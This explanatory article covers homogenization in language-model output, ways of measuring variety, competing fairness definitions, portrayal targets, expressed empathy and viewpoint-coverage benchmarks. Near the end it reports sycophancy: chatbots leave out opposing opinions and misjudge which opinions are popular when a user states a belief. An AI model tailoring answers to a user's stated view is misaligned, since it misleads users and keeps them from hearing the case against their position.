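# Diversity, Fairness and Empathy in AI Output, and Whether They Are Safety Priorities

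## What diversity, fairness and empathy mean in AI output

Researchers, developers and critics look for diversity, fairness and empathy in the text and pictures that AI systems produce. Roughly, diverse output varies and includes many kinds of people and opinions, fair output does not wrong anyone because of the group they belong to, and empathic output responds to what a person feels. Each word has several meanings, so two people who both want a "fair" chatbot may want conflicting changes. The larger question is whether developers should treat these properties as AI safety issues, and how much effort they deserve compared with other AI risks.

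Two ordinary requests help to distinguish diversity, fairness and empathy. One user asks a chatbot for a short love story about a nurse, and another asks whether the voting age should be lowered to sixteen.

### Three senses of diversity

Suppose the first user asks for the nurse story again and again. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model from the company Anthropic, and collected 201 stories from one prompt. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) The nurse was almost always called Sarah and her admirer Marcus. They met by chance during a hospital shift, did each other small kindnesses and quietly fell in love. These stories lack output variety, which is how much a model's answers differ when users make the same request many times. The loss of output variety, within one model or across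 many, is called homogenization.

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik, 2025) uses a scheme from other sciences that describes diversity by how many kinds of thing there are, how evenly the items are spread across the kinds, and how far apart the kinds are. For example, a set of two hundred hospital romances and one bank robbery story has two kinds that are very far apart, but almost all the items belong to one of them. Across more than 300 papers, the survey found many measures that count kinds or average distances, but almost none that measure evenness alone.

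Outputs can also differ in wording while saying much the same thing, so a check for repeated phrases alone can show an improvement even as meanings become more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model. On a story-writing task, one line of versions rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied wording but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a measure of varied meaning.

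A separate sense of diversity is portrayal, meaning which kinds of people appear in the output and how it depicts them. Rios-Sialer had three other language models judge the nurse's gender in each story. On average, they classified the nurse as a woman in 73 percent of the stories and as a man in under 2 percent, and found the gender unclear in the rest. Researchers who study one sense of diversity often leave out the other. For instance, *Mind the Gap* (2025) acknowledges the work on how models depict minority groups but covers only variety of language.

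Viewpoint coverage is the share of real people's opinions that an answer represents. On the voting-age question, a reply that argues only for sixteen covers less than one that also gives the case for eighteen. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for the aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable views in one answer.

A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. It might write a thousand stories with inventive plots but name the main character Sarah in all of them. Half the nurses in its stories could be men, yet every story could be the same hospital romance. If a model gives everyone who asks about the voting age the same careful survey of the arguments, its answers have high coverage but hardly any variety. If it instead argues for sixteen in some answers and eighteen in others, its answers vary, but each user sees only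 one side.

### How developers make a language model

Knowing how developers build a program helps explain why it would tell one story 201 times. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual process. Developers first train a network to predict which word or piece of a word (a token) comes next, given the beginning of a document. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, some executive orders and the calendar for 2009.

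Post-training then turns this model into an assistant. Developers first continue training it to predict text, now using examples in which good replies follow questions, so that it learns the format. Next, people or other models compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Newer methods add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Example answers train the model token by token, whereas ratings apply to whole replies, including their tone. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that developers can optimise a model for it too much.

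The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. For a request x and a reply y made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(y | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A language model defines a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt, and a user sees one reply drawn from it. A single story about a woman nurse therefore doesn't show how the model usually portrays nurses. Claims about variety or portrayal concern the whole distribution, which researchers have to estimate from many replies.

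The distribution also explains how a modest skew can become a total one. Suppose a model writing stories about nurses gives each nurse an 87 percent chance of being a woman and a 13 percent chance of being a man. Random draws will then give about 13 men in 100 stories. If the program always picks the more likely option, there will be none, and training that shifts probability towards that option has much the same effect. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations. For two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender.

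### Fairness to individuals, to groups and in depiction

Computer scientists worked out most of their definitions of fairness for programs that sort people, such as those that decide on loans or bail. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, begin from equal treatment of individuals: people who are alike for the purpose at hand should get alike results. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people and require that the program's decisions about them, M(x) and M(y), which may involve chance, differ by no more than that:

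D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

This definition of fairness depends on d, the measure of how alike two applicants are, and somebody has to choose that measure. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their scheme, and they want the measure to be public and open to argument.

Fairness can also mean equal results across groups. The simplest version, statistical parity, requires the people who are accepted to have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. Dwork and colleagues object that a firm can meet this requirement in bad faith, for example by deliberately accepting the wrong members of a minority. Finally, faithful portrayal applies to how groups are depicted, rather than to decisions such as loans or admissions. It requires that a group be shown as it is, neither caricatured nor left out.

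A hypothetical case shows how these conflict. A model screens 200 applicants for a nursing course, half from the north of a city and half from the south. Its only information is whether each applicant's school record is strong or weak. In both areas, 80 percent of applicants with strong records would finish the course, compared with 20 percent of those with weak records.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
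| Strong records | 75 | 25 |
| Weak records | 25 | 75 |
| Would finish the course | 65 | 35 |
| Would finish and have strong records | 60 | 20 |

Admitting everyone with a strong record treats applicants with similar records the same way. It also admits three northerners for every southerner, and it rejects 15 of the 35 southerners who would have finished, compared with 5 of the 65 northerners. The college could equalize results by admitting 50 applicants from each group, but then 25 northerners with strong records would lose their places to 25 southerners with weak ones, and the number who finish would drop from 80 to 65. Suppose the model is then asked for 100 stories about applicants who would finish if admitted. To reflect this pool accurately, 65 of the stories would have to feature northerners, so an even split would misrepresent it.

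Better engineering would not remove the clash. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions that a fair score might meet. First, in each group, 80 percent of the people who score 80 percent should succeed, and likewise for other scores. Second, people who will succeed should have the same average score in both groups. Third, so should people who will fail. The paper proves that no scoring method meets all three unless prediction is perfect or the groups succeed at the same rate. In the nursing case, a score of 0.8 or 0.2 means the same chance of finishing in the north as in the south, yet the northerners who would finish average 0.75 and the southerners who would finish average 0.54. The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest. Critics found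 that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that its scores were equally accurate as probabilities for both groups, which is compatible with the critics' finding.

Fairness is harder to define for chatbots because they have no single purpose for which people could count as alike. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that different populations and uses impose different requirements, and that no general-purpose model can meet them all at once. This is an argument against certifying a model as fair in general, but a developer can still test one use, such as screening nurses, against one stated definition. That definition should not always be identical treatment. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) therefore tests for difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where facts or law call for it and alike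 elsewhere.

### What a portrayal should match

Whether a portrayal is faithful depends on the standard used to judge it. According to Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, most work on generated images uses one of two standards, either equal shares for every group or the shares reported in official statistics. Some researchers ask for images of every group to be of equal quality. Smith and colleagues use "bias" only for a measured skew and "fairness" for the standard by which someone judges it. This distinction is useful because the same measurement can look mild or severe depending on the standard.

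In the nurse stories, when the judges settled on a gender, they read the nurse as a woman about 98 percent of the time. Women make up about 87 percent of American nurses, so the stories are 11 percentage points above the workforce share and 48 points above an equal split. Rios-Sialer mentions another possible target, the stories that people write, such as television comedy scripts. A model could well match those while missing both other targets.

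In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, 78 percent of the engineers Google's Gemini 2.5 generated were women, compared with 15 percent of engineers in the United States. Gemini's figure is 63 percentage points too high if the output should match the workforce, but only 28 points too high if it should show equal shares of men and women. The actual workforce is further from equal shares, at 35 points too low.

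Output that mirrors the world is accurate, and a user who wants realistic characters for a training exercise may need that. But van der Linden and colleagues treat labour statistics as a baseline and not as an ideal, since faithful copies of an unequal workforce can make the inequality look natural. For some prompts, such as "a smiling person", there are no statistics to match. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built an image tool that uses equal shares in such cases, about 16.7 percent for each of six skin types. Users can also declare their own target, which may be a social goal that no statistics support, and the tool records the choice so that others can dispute it. Nizam and Davis do not claim to know the correct target, and their tool does not settle who should choose it when millions of people see the pictures.

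Deciding whether a model passes requires both a target and a limit on how far the model can miss it. Smith and colleagues found that most studies never state that limit.

### Empathy, and the words that express it

Psychologists divide empathy into parts. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) lists three: understanding what another person thinks or feels, sharing the feeling, and being moved by it to want to relieve the person's suffering. These are commonly called cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassionate concern. They don't always occur together. For example, a con artist may understand a widow's loneliness perfectly and feel no concern for her. Some people don't count all three as empathy. *Empathy at the Gates* notes that critics of empathy often use the word only for sharing feelings, and regard compassion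 as separate and better.

Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience and so cannot share in anyone's. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* counters that medicine usually requires only that a clinician understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding, and that AI could plausibly meet this standard. The two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of empathy, and some of the argument over whether AI can be empathic comes from this difference.

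Two further terms, expressed empathy and perceived empathy, are more useful for AI output. Expressed empathy consists of words that show understanding of and concern for a person's feelings, whatever lies behind them. Lambert imagines a user in a panic about tomorrow's presentation. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A reply with more expressed empathy first says that this sounds stressful and that the reaction is normal, then gives similar advice. Perceived empathy is how understood or cared for readers say they feel, or think another person would feel. Wenger and colleagues measured it by asking people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for." Perceived empathy can depend on more than the words. In an earlier experiment that Wenger and colleagues describe, every participant received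 a reply written by AI, and participants rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author.

Tests of output can measure only expressed and perceived empathy. To go further, researchers have to look inside the model. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while it processed descriptions of emotional situations. The best classifier picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 54.6 percent for a classifier given only the words of the description. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to achieve most of that accuracy. The result is evidence that the model carries information about the user's emotion, which cognitive empathy would require, but it is not evidence either way about whether the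 model feels anything. Bollepally and colleagues use the term "affective empathy" to mean producing a fitting response, not sharing a feeling.

### Two questions about safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, though its practitioners disagree about which harms it covers. AI ethics is the research tradition concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. Whether diversity, fairness and empathy belong to AI safety is a separate question from how much money, staff and attention they should get. Rios-Sialer answers both together by arguing that AI safety should make homogenization central to its work, but the answers can differ. A laboratory might class a skewed screening tool as a safety problem and still rank it well below the risk of cyberattacks. The college that uses the tool might not consider it a safety problem at all, yet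 fix it before anything else.

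## Why trained models repeat themselves and how to restore variety

Rios-Sialer's 201 nurse stories came from one prompt and one small model, so they cannot show how common homogenization is or what causes it. To find out, researchers give many models the same requests many times and measure how much the answers differ. Researchers disagree about homogenization partly because they use different measures.

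### Measuring output variety

The most common measure is mean pairwise similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers and takes the average. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. This method doesn't require researchers to define the kinds of answer beforehand, but the average is hard to interpret. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort answers to 15 prompts by their main idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short English sentences about time.

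Other measures begin by sorting answers into kinds and finding the share p of each kind. Entropy is zero when all the answers are of one kind and rises as they spread out:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of distinct answers. If a model produces four kinds equally often, this number is four. If 100 nurse stories include 90 hospital romances, 5 ghost stories and 5 heists, H is about 0.39 and the effective number is about 1.5, even though there are three kinds. A related measure is the collision probability, the chance that two random answers are of the same kind. Here it is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 0.82. Its inverse, about 1.2, is also an effective number, but it gives rare kinds less weight.

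These numbers depend on how the stories are sorted into kinds. If each new patient's name counted as a new kind of story, there would seem to be plenty of variety. The numbers also depend on sample size, because a small sample misses rare kinds and so understates the variety of the more varied model. Very different distributions can also give the same number. An effective number near two could mean two equally common answers, or one favourite and many rare ones.

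Counts of distinct words and phrases can rise while meanings converge, as they did in the Olmo 3 stories. Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness. No measure of variety alone shows whether the variety is useful, since a model that gave sixteen different wrong answers to the same sum would score well.

### Where training narrows the answers

Olmo 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, which makes it easier to find where variety is lost. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of training that start from the same base model. Two of them, Think and Instruct, go through the usual stages of training on example answers, then on preferences, then by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third line, RL-Zero, goes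 straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to fiction, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
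| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think examples were about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, whereas the Instruct examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data help determine when variety disappears. The comparison is confounded, though, because the Instruct line began from the Think model after its first stage and had to recover from the variety already lost. Both lines ended with about the same variety. When the researchers made the Think models skip their written reasoning, accuracy fell but variety did not return, so reasoning before answering did not cause the loss.

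Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. Under 10 percent remained on the programming test HumanEval, around 60 percent in mathematics and 83 percent on a test of following formatting instructions.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the problem back to the base model. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on just under a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to answer a request for a metaphor, but none concerned the five topics in the test. The tuned model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between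 48 and 92 percent of answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was between 1 and 12 percent. The model did not pick up food comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

Fortier and colleagues also produced the effect without any training. When they had base models complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, Llama's completion was a river 87 percent of the time and Olmo 3's was a thief 85 percent of the time.

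These results are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, because a base model can favour the river from the start and still mention it much more often after post-training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found direct evidence of this by reading the probabilities that base models assign to one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. In 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance, the answer that most chatbots give was already the base models' top choice among about six popular candidates. Training on examples did not increase that percentage, but in the largest model it raised the chatbots' usual answer from 0.44 to 0.58 of the candidates' total probability.

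Example answers can introduce a preference as well as amplify one, though Fortier and colleagues also claim they can only amplify. In their own experiment, the sandwich metaphor took hold after five to seven copies. Parikh found that one Olmo base model, asked to pick a word, never produced "serendipity" in 199 tries, but produced it in 27 of 198 after training on examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Commercial training sets are large enough to contain thousands of examples of a habit.

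Training on examples can also make a model too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided a model's collision probability by that of the source it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and below 1 means it is too varied. Small models trained from scratch on very little data from an artificial language were too varied. Even before fine-tuning, two of four existing models were more varied than human programmers on programming problems, and the other two were more uniform.

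More data moved both kinds of model towards the human level. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models began with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After training on about 3,000 human answers, every model had a median ratio within 10 percent of 1 on every survey, although one model first became much more uniform. The paper also proves that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much worse the model predicts the source's answers than the source's own probabilities would. A model that imitates its source closely enough therefore has about as much variety as the source. This is more encouraging when the source is a population of survey respondents than when it is two other language models.

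### How a small preference becomes a large one

Training on preferences aims instead for a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is:

new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a model gives two answers 50 percent of the time each, and raters slightly prefer the first, so its reward is 0.1 higher. With the penalty β at 0.05, training multiplies the first answer's weight relative to the second by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which makes the new shares about 88 and 12 percent. Raising β to 0.1 would give 73 and 27 percent, and lowering it to 0.02 would give the first answer more than 99 percent. This happens even when training works perfectly, and collecting more ratings would not change it.

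Two answers of equal quality would keep their original proportions if raters were indifferent between them. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, raters are not indifferent, because they systematically favour familiar text. A simple way to model this is to add a bonus of α × ln(old P) to the reward. The formula then becomes:

new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

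With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 3. Two equally good answers that began at 60 and 40 percent would end at 77 and 23 percent. Common answers gain at the expense of equally good rare ones.

The formula applies to direct preference optimization as well as to reinforcement learning with a penalty, but not to Olmo 3's last stage, which has no penalty. It also doesn't imply that the preference stage always reduces variety the most. The Think model lost only 4 points there, probably because its answers were already so alike that raters had little to choose between. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which, by contrast, training on examples preserved variety and preference optimization reduced it.

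### Different models with similar answers

Switching between companies' models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests based on real ones. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In a two-dimensional plot, the models' metaphors for time formed a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

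Schaeffer and colleagues found that the plot was misleading. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90 percent of the time metaphors mentioned a river, only 3 percent mentioned weaving, and the rest used many different rare comparisons. This changes the description of the answers more than the conclusion that they lack variety, since 90 percent still used the same image. But time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

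Their more serious objection is to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* used as its reference point the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that express different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, so some excess similarity remains, though much less than the first baseline implied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so it is also unclear how much they would repeat themselves.

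Parikh's census counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, eight times each. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of all replies. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46 percent of replies were "serendipity". Replies that differed from the most common answer usually matched each other. For example, mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup.

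For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with people, using published records of the first example that American students gave. The most common answer made up 69 percent of model replies and 36 percent of human ones. For trees, 95 percent of model replies were "oak", compared with 31 percent of the students' replies. Model replies were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is rough because the students answered around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could, but the procedure alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The census does not show whether models' essays or stories are equally uniform. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a much smaller effect in longer texts. Across 75,800 reviews for a machine-learning conference, average similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-written reviews and 0.467 among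 the others.

People looking for information can also search the web. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, broke the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. To avoid understating the variety of the more varied models, they cut the samples down to equal estimated completeness. GPT-5, the most varied model, produced an effective number of 2,621 distinct claims per topic on average. Up to 40 pages from a Google search contained 3,110, or 18.7 percent more, and the method probably underestimates the search figure. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the web's additional claims could be wrong.

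Wright and colleagues also found that newer models generally make more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Parikh found no general trend over time in how conventional models' one-word answers are. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, while several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. The two findings are compatible, because a model can include more facts in its essays and still always give the same answer when asked to name a tree.

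### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature (T), a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 88 and 12 percent become 73 and 27. This happens at every token, including those where only one choice makes sense, so high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a filter that removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, but 81 percent of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that ratings collected by min-p's own inventors show no gain in variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. Many users also cannot control the temperature. When Parikh set it to zero,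 47 of the 105 services showed no sign of applying the setting.

Users can also reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five versions, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any good. Asking for something unusual can also replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of the usual 4, but 44 percent of the answers were durian.

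Models have particular trouble choosing at random when asked. In one task in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. As the title indicates, such models can still describe the distribution they fail to produce, and verbalized sampling uses this ability. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and an ordinary program draws one at random using the stated probabilities. The model is less likely to repeat itself because the first joke is already in its context when it writes the second.

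In verbalized sampling, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers at once. At 100 answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8 out of 100 for coverage with the plain request and 87.2 when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the scores were 92.4 and 93.8. Someone who wants a wider choice of story ideas can therefore start by asking for a long list.

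Developers can do more, because they control the training. For example, they can reward variety directly. The model writes several answers to the same request, and each answer's reward combines its quality with how much it differs from the others. Without the quality score, the model could earn a high reward for writing varied nonsense. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a related method that adds special tokens to the request, each selecting a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary on demand, and reports that this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and code.

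A developer could also use more varied examples. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing them from many models instead of one or two, though they expect this to slow the loss of variety more than prevent it. For factual topics, giving the model web pages to read raised the average effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,600 in the study by Wright and colleagues.

Skipping most of post-training also preserves variety, but so far it has produced much worse answers than full post-training. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in fiction, but a language model used as a judge picked its stories over the base model's only about half the time. It picked the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. On school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models got 50 to 61 percent right on the first try, compared with 93 percent for Think.

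### When sameness is useful

Someone who asks for the boiling point of water or the dose of a medicine should get the same correct answer every time. Similarly, on HumanEval, almost all of the variety that training removed came from wrong programs. But uniformity is harmful when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model they tested.

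A question can also have many correct answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often give only a few standard ones. A student who asks for an example of a prime number loses little by always hearing 7, but one who asks for explanations of a historical event may never learn that other explanations exist.

Variety also helps with hard problems when someone can check the attempts. On HumanEval, the Think model solved 87.7 percent of problems on the first try and the Instruct model solved 81.2 percent. With sixteen tries, Instruct overtook Think, 98.2 percent to 95.7, because Think's later attempts mostly repeated its first.

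## Whose opinions appear in the answers

A model's answers can vary widely and still leave out opinions that millions of people hold. To measure viewpoint coverage, researchers need a standard for which opinions should appear and where.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* sets out three such standards. One of them, Overton pluralism, requires a single answer to contain every reasonable view. The paper counts a view as correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. A view is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The paper calls the set of reasonable views on a question its Overton window, after the political science term for the policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

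Steerable pluralism means that a model should faithfully reflect a particular outlook when asked to, such as how a libertarian or a Buddhist would see the voting age. Distributional pluralism means that, across many replies, the model should give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 percent of a country's adults favour a voting age of sixteen and the rest favour eighteen, about 30 of every 100 replies should favour sixteen.

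The right standard depends on the use. Someone making up their mind about the voting age needs an Overton-pluralistic answer, which gives the reasons on each side. A novelist, or a student practising for a debate, needs a steerable model. A researcher piloting a survey needs a distributional model, and would learn little from one that wrote the same balanced essay every time. But a distributional model would be poorly suited to giving advice, since each user would hear only one side.

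Each standard also has its own problems. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and nobody has settled which population a chatbot used worldwide should match. A steerable model may answer with a stereotype of the group. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overstate the climate concern of less worried groups and understate that of more worried groups. The models also applied the same gender differences to every ethnic group, which was accurate for White and Hispanic Americans but wrong for Black Americans. An audit that looked at gender and ethnicity separately could miss that error. American federal agencies already use AI tools to analyse public comments on environmental rules, so such errors could mislead officials about what the public wants.

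Post-training may help a model meet one standard of pluralism while hurting it on another. The *Roadmap* presents evidence that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long chatbot answers usually mention a few perspectives. Both can be true, for example if a model gives everyone the same list of three arguments.

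### How OvertonBench measures coverage

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OvertonBench, which measures how much of the Overton window an answer covers. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Eight models answered 60 questions, 15 on political disputes such as gun control and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family.

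For each of three questions, each participant wrote a short statement of their own view and rated how well each model's answer represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also read at least ten statements by other participants and marked whether they agreed with each one.

These votes determine the list of viewpoints. A clustering algorithm puts people who voted alike in the same group, and chooses the number of groups that separates them most clearly. On gun control it found six. The researchers therefore did not need to write a list of opinions in advance or trust a language model to sort them. A model covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give its answer an average rating of at least 4. For each question:

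coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. If a model covers 2 of 4 viewpoints on one question and 1 of 5 on another, its score is (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35. Every question counts equally, however many viewpoints it has, so the score differs slightly from the share of all viewpoints covered, which is 3/9, or about 0.33.

The score also counts every viewpoint within a question equally. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a gun-control answer that scores 0.33 because it represents only two of the six groups, one with 61 percent of participants and one with 5 percent. The same answer scores about 0.66 on a version that weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it.

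The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. A model that covered one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and that the models covered a little over two. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the score rises only to 0.69. On the weighted version, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower than a hypothetical model that always satisfied only the largest group.

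This last result may partly reflect the method. People in a large group still differ from one another, so an average of 4 may be harder to reach. About 60 people answered each question, so the result for a small group, such as the 5 percent who share a viewpoint, rests on about three people's ratings. The ranking also depends on the subject, since OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but worst, by the weighted score, on the others.

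### Replacing the raters with a model

Repeating a study of this size for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an automated judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and ratings of other models' answers, and had it predict that person's rating of one more model's answer. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

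The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, where 1 would mean the same order, but this comes from replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings of the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The automated judge may still help a developer compare versions of one model, but the published scores give little reason to trust it for ranking different models.

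### How the request changes the answer

OvertonBench uses neutral questions, but real users often reveal what they think. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects chatbot answers. They collected about 1,200 threads from Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal disputes, split the comments into single opinions and grouped those with the same meaning. A language model then checked which groups each answer covered. Coverage fell when the request included the user's own belief, mainly because the answers left out opposing opinions.

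The stated belief also affected judgements about what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two opinions in a thread had received more votes. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when the request was neutral and 71.2 percent when it included a belief. This is a form of sycophancy, and it makes people who already hold a view less likely to hear the case against it.

Reddit users are not typical of the public, and Mundada and colleagues accept that their results apply to that platform. Their automated checker agreed with human raters on 80 percent of 100 test pairs, and most of its errors came from accepting an opinion that was close but different. This probably makes all the coverage figures too high. It is less likely to explain the drop, because the same checker assessed the answers with and without a stated belief.

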